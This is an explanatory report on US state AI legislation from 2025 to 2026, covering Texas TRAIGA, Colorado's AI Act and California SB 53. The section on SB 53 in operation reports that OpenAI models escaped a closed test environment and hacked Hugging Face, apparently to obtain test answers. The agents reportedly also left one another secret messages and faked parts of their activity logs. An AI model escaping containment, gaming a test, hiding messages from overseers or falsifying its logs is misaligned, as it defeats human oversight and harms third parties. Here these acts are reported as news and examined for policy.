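# State AI lawmaking after the federal moratorium failed, July 2025 to December 2026

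## The failed federal moratorium and Texas's AI law, May to July 2025

Most US law specific to artificial intelligence comes from the states. By mid-2025, Congress had passed no general AI statute, while state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. Most state AI bills do not become law. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted just over 149 key AI laws enacted since 2019 in at least 40 states, under both Republican and Democratic governments.

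In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed to stop states from enforcing state AI laws for ten years. The Senate struck the proposal on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and the states kept legislating. Colorado delayed and later replaced its 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, both safety laws for the developers of the most powerful models. In December 2025 President Donald Trump renewed the federal effort against state AI laws by signing Executive Order 14365.

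State officials sometimes gave their reasons for acting, which is decent evidence of how far the threat shaped what the states did. Often the only evidence is the order of dates, which is weaker. Texas is a good first case because its governor signed an AI law nine days before the Senate vote and gave his view of the moratorium in writing.

### Preemption

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer written for Congress, distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when Congress's intent to displace state law is implicit in the federal law's structure and purpose. Implied preemption usually arises from a conflict, either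 because a company cannot obey both laws at once or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

Federal standards also differ in whether they let states set stricter rules. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so a state may require employers to pay more. A federal ceiling displaces stricter state rules as well. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a later edition of the same primer, treats interference with a federal "regulatory ceiling" as one way a state law can become an unlawful obstacle. The moratorium did not fit either pattern well, because it would have displaced state rules without putting any federal rule in their place.

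The 2025 fight over the moratorium centered on a bill because Congress can preempt state law by statute. A president generally cannot do so alone, the legal research group LawAI explains, because an executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, not a law enacted by Congress. The Brennan Center notes that state laws must be consistent with the Constitution and federal statutes, whatever the White House directs. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress.

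### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the moratorium into the budget reconciliation bill in mid-May 2025. It would have barred states and their subdivisions from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI and general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 to 214.

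Reconciliation allows the Senate to pass a bill by simple majority, but Senate rules limit such bills to taxing and spending. A ban on state enforcement alone was hard to fit within that limit. In June Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on money from BEAD, the $42.5 billion federal program that pays for broadband in poorly served areas. This was no longer strictly preemption, since a state could keep its AI laws and forgo the grant. Cruz maintained that a revised version applied only to a new sum of $500 million, while Democrats read the wording as putting grants that states had already won at risk. Texas had the largest BEAD allocation of any state, about $3.3 billion.

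Supporters of the moratorium objected to a patchwork of state laws. A developer offers the same model in every state, so they argued that fifty sets of definitions and duties would multiply its costs, and that this would hurt a start-up more than Google. Some added that the burden would help China. Opponents, including 40 state attorneys general of both parties, replied that Congress had nothing ready to replace the state laws, and that consumers would spend a decade without protection against harms already under way. The merits of the moratorium depended on what Congress would do during the pause. If it soon passed a national standard, the gap in protection would be short and the rules would be more uniform. If it did nothing, the moratorium would amount to deregulation and would also have removed the main pressure on Congress to act. The count of 1,000 bills supports the patchwork argument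 less than it seems to, because a bill that never passes imposes no duties.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about what the moratorium would do to her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. An exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and children's advocates objected that this condition would undo much of the exemptions' effect. Blackburn withdrew her support on 30 June and sponsored the amendment to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The near-unanimous vote overstates the depth of the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to strike it once the compromise had collapsed.

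### How the Texas bill shrank

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, was originally much closer to Colorado's law. In a draft that circulated in 2024, titled *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, algorithmic discrimination covered any unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavored people on grounds such as race, age or disability. The word "impact" extended the definition to unintended harm.

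Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed the bill as HB 1709 just before Christmas 2024. Fortune (2025) described it as largely concerned with AI-powered discrimination, unlike the bill on catastrophic risks that California's governor had vetoed that September. The filed version no longer included the draft's private right of action, which would have let individuals sue. According to TCJL, a Texas business group, every business group that responded to the draft had asked for that removal. TCJL was otherwise disappointed by how little had changed.

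The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* would have imposed heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision about, for example, a job, a loan, housing or health care. The bill required developers, distributors and deployers (the businesses that put a system to use) to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It required developers to give each deployer a written report on the system's limits and training data. Deployers had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification. Consumers would have been told that a system was helping to decide their case and which factors it used, and they could have appealed a decision that harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bill exempted small businesses.

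Almost none of this survived. Capriglione filed a slimmer bill, HB 149, on 14 March 2025. As first filed, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* applied to anyone developing or deploying an AI system in Texas and had no "high-risk" category to limit its reach. The law therefore covered more systems than the earlier bill would have, but required far less of developers and deployers.

*The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, a critical analysis, attributes the retreat to a change in Washington. After Trump took office in January, it says, technology lobbyists pressed harder against AI rules of any kind, and Capriglione's fellow Republicans "felt the weather change." That may well be right, but it infers motives from the outside. It also concerns the general political climate, not the moratorium. The Texas House passed HB 149 by 146 to 3 on 23 April, some three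 weeks before the moratorium text appeared in Congress. Only the final Texas votes came after that text appeared. The Texas Senate passed an amended version by 31 to 0 on 23 May, the day after the US House vote, and the Texas House accepted the amendments by 121 to 17 on 30 May.

Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill and four other AI-related bills on 22 June, according to GovTech's *Texas Gov. Signs Multiple AI Bills Despite Federal Moratorium*. His message, which accompanies the signed copy of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), is almost entirely about the moratorium. Abbott described the ten-year ban and the possible loss of "substantial federal funds", and wrote that he was signing because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say." If Congress prohibited enforcement, he wrote, he would instruct state agencies to do whatever was necessary to protect the funding.

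This is direct evidence of limited federal influence. The threat did not stop Abbott from signing, and nothing in the message suggests that it altered the law's text. It did affect his plan for enforcement, since he was ready to let the law go unenforced to keep the money. TRAIGA also cannot be a response to the moratorium's failure, because he signed it before the moratorium failed.

### What TRAIGA prohibits

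The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* took effect on 1 January 2026. Its final text relies mainly on a short list of forbidden purposes for AI.

| Forbidden conduct | Who is bound | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Inciting or encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | Anyone | The developer or deployer "intentionally aims" at it |
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified or out-of-context harm, or infringes legal rights | Government bodies | Intent to assign a score |
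| Identifying individuals from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without consent and in breach of their rights | Government bodies | Purpose of identifying a specific person |
| Impairing rights under the US Constitution | Anyone | Sole intent |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Anyone, with carve-outs for insurers and banks | Intent |
| Producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Anyone | Sole intent |
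| Sexual text conversations in which the system imitates a child | Anyone | Intentional development or distribution |

Nearly every row depends on what someone intended, whereas HB 1709 often depended on what a system did. HB 1709 prohibited manipulative techniques with "the objective or the effect" of distorting a person's behavior, and it covered any system "capable of producing" unlawful sexual images. The final law's ban requires "sole intent," so it does not cover a general-purpose image generator that people use to make deepfakes, because the developer has other purposes for it. An older Texas biometric statute still governs private companies that collect fingerprints or face scans. TRAIGA amends that statute so that the presence of someone's photograph online does not alone count as consent, unless that person made the image public. It also exempts the use of biometric data for training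 AI, unless the system is used to identify specific individuals.

The law places its firmest positive duties on government. A state agency that offers an AI system to consumers must tell them in plain language that they are dealing with AI, even if this is obvious. Health care providers must give patients the same notice when AI is used in their treatment, by the date of first treatment except in an emergency. Agencies must also report on their use of AI to the Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR), and the commission that periodically reviews whether an agency should continue to exist must now consider how it uses AI. However, an agency need not carry out a mandatory duty in any fiscal year for which the legislature has not appropriated money to fund it.

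TRAIGA overrides every city or county rule on the use of AI systems. Congress was then proposing a similar override of state AI rules, including those of Texas.

### Enforcement and the sandbox

Only the attorney general can sue under TRAIGA. Once a consumer files a complaint through a form on the attorney general's website, the office can issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information. It can ask what the system is for, what kinds of data went into it, how the company measures its performance and what its known limitations are. HB 1709 would have let the office investigate whenever it had reasonable cause, even without a complaint.

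An attorney general who finds a violation must notify the company in writing and then wait 60 days, twice the cure period in HB 1709. A company that fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies faces no suit. Otherwise the civil penalties are:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court considers curable, or for breaking a written assurance that the company has cured one
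- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the court considers uncurable
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues

HB 1709 had set a penalty of $50,000 to $100,000 for an ordinary uncured violation, the most common kind, so that penalty fell by about four fifths or more. The other two penalty ranges did not change. A state agency can impose additional sanctions on a business it licenses, including a penalty of up to $100,000, but only if the business has been found in violation and the attorney general recommends sanctions.

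A company is also not liable when somebody else misuses its system, or when it discovers the violation through its own testing. The same is true of violations it finds in an internal review, if it substantially complies with a recognized risk framework such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. The law presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but no section of the chapter requires reasonable care. The phrase looks like a remnant of HB 1709, under which defendants had to earn the presumption by carrying out duties that the legislature later deleted.

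The law's main benefit to industry is a regulatory sandbox. A company can apply to DIR to test an AI system for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without the license or registration that Texas would normally require. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies cannot punish the company for breaking a rule that the program has waived, but DIR cannot waive the prohibitions in the table above. Participants report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback. A seven-member Texas Artificial Intelligence Council advises on the program and on AI policy generally. It cannot issue binding rules, although its counterpart in HB 1709 could have done so.

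### A lender's model

Suppose a Texas lender trains a model on its past loans to predict who will repay. Race is not an input, but the model gives weight to how long applicants have lived at their current address, which counts against Black applicants who repay as reliably as everyone else. The model approves 70 percent of creditworthy white applicants and 50 percent of creditworthy Black applicants. The lender did not intend this gap, and no one has checked for it.

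TRAIGA forbids deploying a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and the lender here has no such intent. The gap of 20 percentage points would not prove intent on its own, because the law provides that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate." A rejected applicant could still use the gap to support a case built on other evidence, such as an email in which a manager welcomed the result. If the lender is a federally insured bank, the case is weaker still, because the law treats such a bank as compliant if it obeys federal and state banking laws.

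The applicant would probably never get that far. TRAIGA does not require a private lender to disclose that a model scored the application or to test the model for bias, so both the lender and the applicant may remain unaware of the gap. The applicant also cannot sue under the act. HB 1709 would have required the lender to check for the problem in a yearly assessment and to tell applicants about the system. The wording of the 2024 draft directly covered discriminatory impact. TRAIGA leaves other civil rights and fair-lending statutes in place, and the applicant may still have a claim under one of them.

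TRAIGA does not define intent. If the lender finds the gap and keeps using the model, a court would have to decide whether that amounts to intent. The lender would argue that it wanted accurate predictions and only tolerated the gap as a side effect.

HB 149's discrimination clause covers only intentional discrimination, so it leaves out the inadvertent bias that legislators heard about. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* for HB 149 records testimony that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" compromise privacy and perpetuate bias. There is a case for requiring intent, because a company knows its own purposes but may not be able to predict every statistical disparity its system will produce, and fear of liability could keep useful systems off the market.

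### TRAIGA in operation, 2026

The visible work in the law's first year was administrative. DIR added questions about AI to its 2026 review of agencies' technology, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*, and published a standard notice that agencies can use to meet the disclosure duty. Appointments to the council were still pending when DIR's director, Tony Sauerhoff, briefed the department's board later in the year, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The sandbox in that headline serves government agencies and comes from a separate law, SB 1964. No company appears to have entered TRAIGA's private-sector sandbox so far.

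The Texas attorney general had until 1 September 2026, eight months after TRAIGA's prohibitions took effect, to put the complaint form online. The office now accepts complaints about AI systems through its privacy form. No suit under TRAIGA seems to have become public by early December 2026.

Texas did bring a large AI case that autumn, under other laws. On 23 October Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide and helped mass shooters. He brought the two counts under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a children's online safety law, the SCOPE Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton wants an injunction that would block minors from using ChatGPT and make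 OpenAI get approval for new models from a court-appointed evaluator. She also reported that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate.

TRAIGA has a clause on AI that encourages self-harm, but Paxton did not invoke it against OpenAI, most likely because of the burden of proof. Under TRAIGA, he would have to show that OpenAI intentionally aimed to encourage suicide, and would first have to give the company 60 days to cure the violation. A deception claim can rest on the difference between what OpenAI told the public about safety and how ChatGPT behaved. This explanation is inferred from the two statutes, and Paxton did not give it himself.

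In November 2026 Texans elected a new governor and a new attorney general who have both promised more regulation of industry, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. From 2027 the new attorney general, rather than Paxton, will decide how Texas uses TRAIGA.

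## Colorado delays its law and California passes SB 53, August and September 2025

Federal pressure on the states continued after the Senate vote. Three weeks later, on 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which again proposed using federal money to discourage state AI regulation. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes the plan's advice that AI-related funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation." The plan did not define either kind of law. It directed the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, to ensure that agencies considered a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary grants, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. It also called for the Federal Communications Commission to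 evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work under the Communications Act of 1934.

The law firm Latham & Watkins likened the funding advice to the failed moratorium. The advice most resembled Cruz's June version, which also worked through grants, but it was weaker because it could only guide how agencies used their existing discretion, while Cruz's text would have been a statute. In September, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies seek temporary waivers from federal rules. The bill would not override state laws, but the framework he published with it called for federal standards to prevent burdensome state regulation. In August and September 2025, states risked losing some future grants, but no federal law stopped them from regulating AI.

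### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado had the most to lose if federal agencies began to penalize states for "burdensome" AI laws. In May 2024, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had signed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

The act closely resembled HB 1709, the Texas bill that HB 149 replaced. It covered the same kind of "high-risk" systems and required developers and deployers to use reasonable care, the standard in negligence law, against algorithmic discrimination. A company could have broken the act by failing to take the precautions that a careful company would take, but not merely because its system produced a disparity. A company that carried out the act's specific duties was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption with evidence.

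Those duties were also much like HB 1709's. Developers had to provide documentation, and deployers had to complete yearly impact assessments and notify consumers. Deployers also had to run a risk management program. A person who was turned down could learn the main reasons, correct errors in the data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

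Under the act, a lender like the one in the Texas example would generally have had to check for the gap between its Black and white applicants. Critics objected to the cost of this check, which would fall on every company that used such a system, including the many whose systems did not discriminate.

### The special session of August 2025

When Polis signed the act, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation, and he asked legislators to revise the act if Congress did not replace it with a national approach. On 5 May 2025 he joined Colorado's attorney general and other leading Democrats in asking for a delay until January 2027. Legislators ended their regular session that month without agreeing to a delay.

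Polis then called a special session for 21 August, mainly to repair the state budget. The federal budget law, which had included the moratorium until the Senate struck it from the bill, had cut Colorado's expected tax revenue by more than $1 billion. He added the AI Act to the agenda because of what it would cost businesses and state and local government.

Legislators filed four competing AI bills. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 act, proposed SB25B-004, which originally would have replaced the act's protections with a new framework based on transparency, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). A rival bipartisan bill relied mostly on the state's existing consumer protection and civil rights laws. Negotiators for consumer groups and technology companies came close to a deal over the weekend, but it collapsed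 because they could not agree on how far a developer should be liable for discrimination that occurs when another business uses its system.

Rodriguez then cut everything from his bill except a delay. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* moves the act's start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026 and leaves its duties unchanged. The phrase "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems" in its title is left over from the earlier draft. The Senate passed the bill on 25 August and the House on 26 August, and Polis signed it on 28 August, according to Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). The delay gave legislators another regular session, from January to May 2026, to settle the argument, and they eventually replaced the act with SB 26-189.

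Federal pressure seems to have mattered much less than cost and industry opposition. Polis and his allies asked for a delay about a week before the moratorium text appeared in Congress, and he had already wanted a national standard for a year. The Action Plan came out four weeks before the special session and may have encouraged the act's opponents, but the only evidence for this is the timing. The clearest federal influence was indirect, through the budget law that caused a shortfall in Colorado's finances. Without that shortfall, Polis might not have called legislators back in August.

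### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether those models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, and to be able to shut them down. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026, according to the bill text on LegiPlex. Eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. In vetoing the bill, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past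 California's AI Law*.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. The group's leaders summed up their approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies would disclose how they managed risk and others could check those disclosures. On 9 July Senator Scott Wiener broadened SB 53 and based it on the report's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

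The amendments came eight days after the US Senate struck the moratorium, which could have made the new provisions unenforceable. The vote removed that obstacle, but the working group's report was the reason for both the content and the timing of the amendments. Wiener had filed SB 53 in January 2025, four months before the moratorium appeared.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. In July it still required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has no audit requirement. Late amendments also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential, a California Legislature analysis shows. *California’s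 AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. In his signing statement he called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. His office described the law as particularly important given "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive ..." in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Abbott in Texas, by contrast, had written about a federal threat.

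### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier models, which it defines by a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the heavier duties fall only on large frontier developers, and affiliates' revenue counts in determining whether a developer is large.

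The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
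- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. California's law does not cover ordinary discrimination, the subject of Colorado's act.

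| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report for a new model | Release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the state a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
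| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Same |
| False or misleading statements | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk | Also banned if they concern compliance with the company's framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gag clauses | Also an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates |
| Civil penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

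The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and uses outside evaluators, among other matters. The law does not set the thresholds or define how much risk is acceptable. But a company that breaks a promise in its own framework breaks state law, which gives it some reason to promise less. The company can weaken its framework later, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

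A developer must report an incident in which someone dies or is injured because model weights were stolen, altered or accessed, or because control of a model was lost. It must also report any catastrophic risk that materializes and any model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring. Deception is reportable only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

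SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes how late amendments narrowed them. "Illusion" is a little strong, since an older labor law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. But the new act does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a grave danger that breaks no law.

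SB 53 as enacted sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Secondary accounts disagree on the maximum, probably because some rely on the bill before its September amendments. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them.

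SB 53 also allows federal rules to substitute for its incident-reporting requirements, though not for its other requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standards, and California will treat it as compliant as long as it does. Failing to follow them violates state law, so California could enforce federal guidance that is voluntary at the federal level. The developer would still have to meet the state's requirements for its framework and transparency reports.

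Under a separate clause, the act does not apply where federal law preempts it. This adds little legally, because the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that matching laws in California and New York could better withstand preemption. New York's RAISE Act was then awaiting the governor's signature. The benefit of matching laws would be mostly political. Congress can displace two state laws as easily as one, but similar laws weaken the complaint that state laws form a patchwork.

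### Disclosure without testing

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess their models and to summarize the results, but it lets them choose the tests. It sets no testing standard, and no state official has to approve a model before its release. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. That objection is hard to answer because the statute gives no agency routine power to inspect a developer's work.

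The law's defenders reply that legislators did not know enough to set good standards. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may entrench the wrong practices, while waiting may leave the public exposed. They argue that SB 53 produces the evidence for better rules later, and they accept that California will need stronger evaluation and incident reporting. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group that proposed the approach and has since joined Anthropic, a developer the law regulates.

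This defense is reasonable for a first law, but it depends on the state receiving the evidence. In the summer of 2026, the state did not receive a report on the most important incident of the year.

### SB 53 in operation, 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the leading companies already had a framework, so publishing one was not a large change for them, and Anthropic posted a version written for the law in December 2025. It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In February 2026, *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law*, a post on the blog Intelligibberish, accused OpenAI of rating its GPT-5.3-Codex model as high-risk and then interpreting its framework to avoid the safeguards for that rating. The blog is a weak source, but similar disputes are likely because each company writes the rules that the state may enforce against it.

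The main test came in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the hacking test. KQED reported that the campaign made more than 17,000 automated actions, and Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part.

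OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like the deception the law describes. Even so, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe as large as the statute specifies.

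Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill would at least have required outside audits by then. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been.

OpenAI may still have violated the law in another way. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that one of the models seemed to have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. If it had, and if OpenAI lacked the safeguards it had promised for that level, the company could owe a penalty for breaking its framework. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this.

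The number of incidents other companies have reported is not public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*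 alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Like Paxton in Texas, Bonta led with older, broader laws. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The attack did more to change the politics of the law. In August OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither bill by itself brought back SB 1047's annual audits.

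Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, directed state agencies to study stronger measures, including outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, independent checks of safety frameworks, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of a critical safety incident. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom again blamed federal inaction, but the order also cites recent hacking by AI agents and apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons.

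The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, go well beyond disclosure. California would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could order the emergency shutdown of a model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before the legislature could act on most of these proposals.

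## Trump's order against state AI laws and New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 to March 2026

Republicans in Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that leaders were considering adding a preemption provision. On 18 November Trump called for a single federal standard, either in the defense bill or in a separate one.

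The attempt to put preemption in the defense bill failed for much the same reasons as the moratorium. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. Republicans were divided, with Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis among the opponents. Supporters also had not agreed on a federal standard to replace the state laws. In early December Scalise said that the defense bill was the wrong place for preemption and that leaders would look for another.

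Trump already had an alternative, a draft executive order that leaked on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported that the draft would deny some BEAD broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December with Cruz beside him.

### The administration's case

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It objects that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups, that some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond their borders.

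The complaint about start-ups applies only weakly to the frontier AI laws of California and New York, which place their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, and more strongly to a law like Colorado's, which covered many ordinary businesses.

Colorado's act is the only state law the order singles out. The order warns that companies might have to make their models give "false results" to keep outcomes equal between groups, though the act required reasonable care rather than equal results. A model could give false results if two groups repay loans at different rates and a lender approves them at the same rate anyway. But the lender in the Texas example was turning away Black applicants who repaid as reliably as white ones, so closing that gap would have made its model more accurate.

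### What the order set in motion

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department established it in a memo dated 9 January 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). The order suggests several legal grounds for its lawsuits:

- **Interstate commerce.** Courts read the Constitution as barring states from discriminating against out-of-state business or burdening interstate trade excessively. The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of this argument in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which live in other states.
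- **Existing federal regulations.** Few federal regulations deal specifically with AI, so there is little for a state law to conflict with.
- **Free speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. This is the most relevant ground for California and New York, whose laws rely on compulsory disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law on social media companies' reports about content moderation probably violated it.

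The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of onerous state laws, but it missed the deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the list had still not appeared, and it does not seem to have appeared since. Some online summaries say that Commerce published it on 11 March, but this is probably a confusion with the due date.

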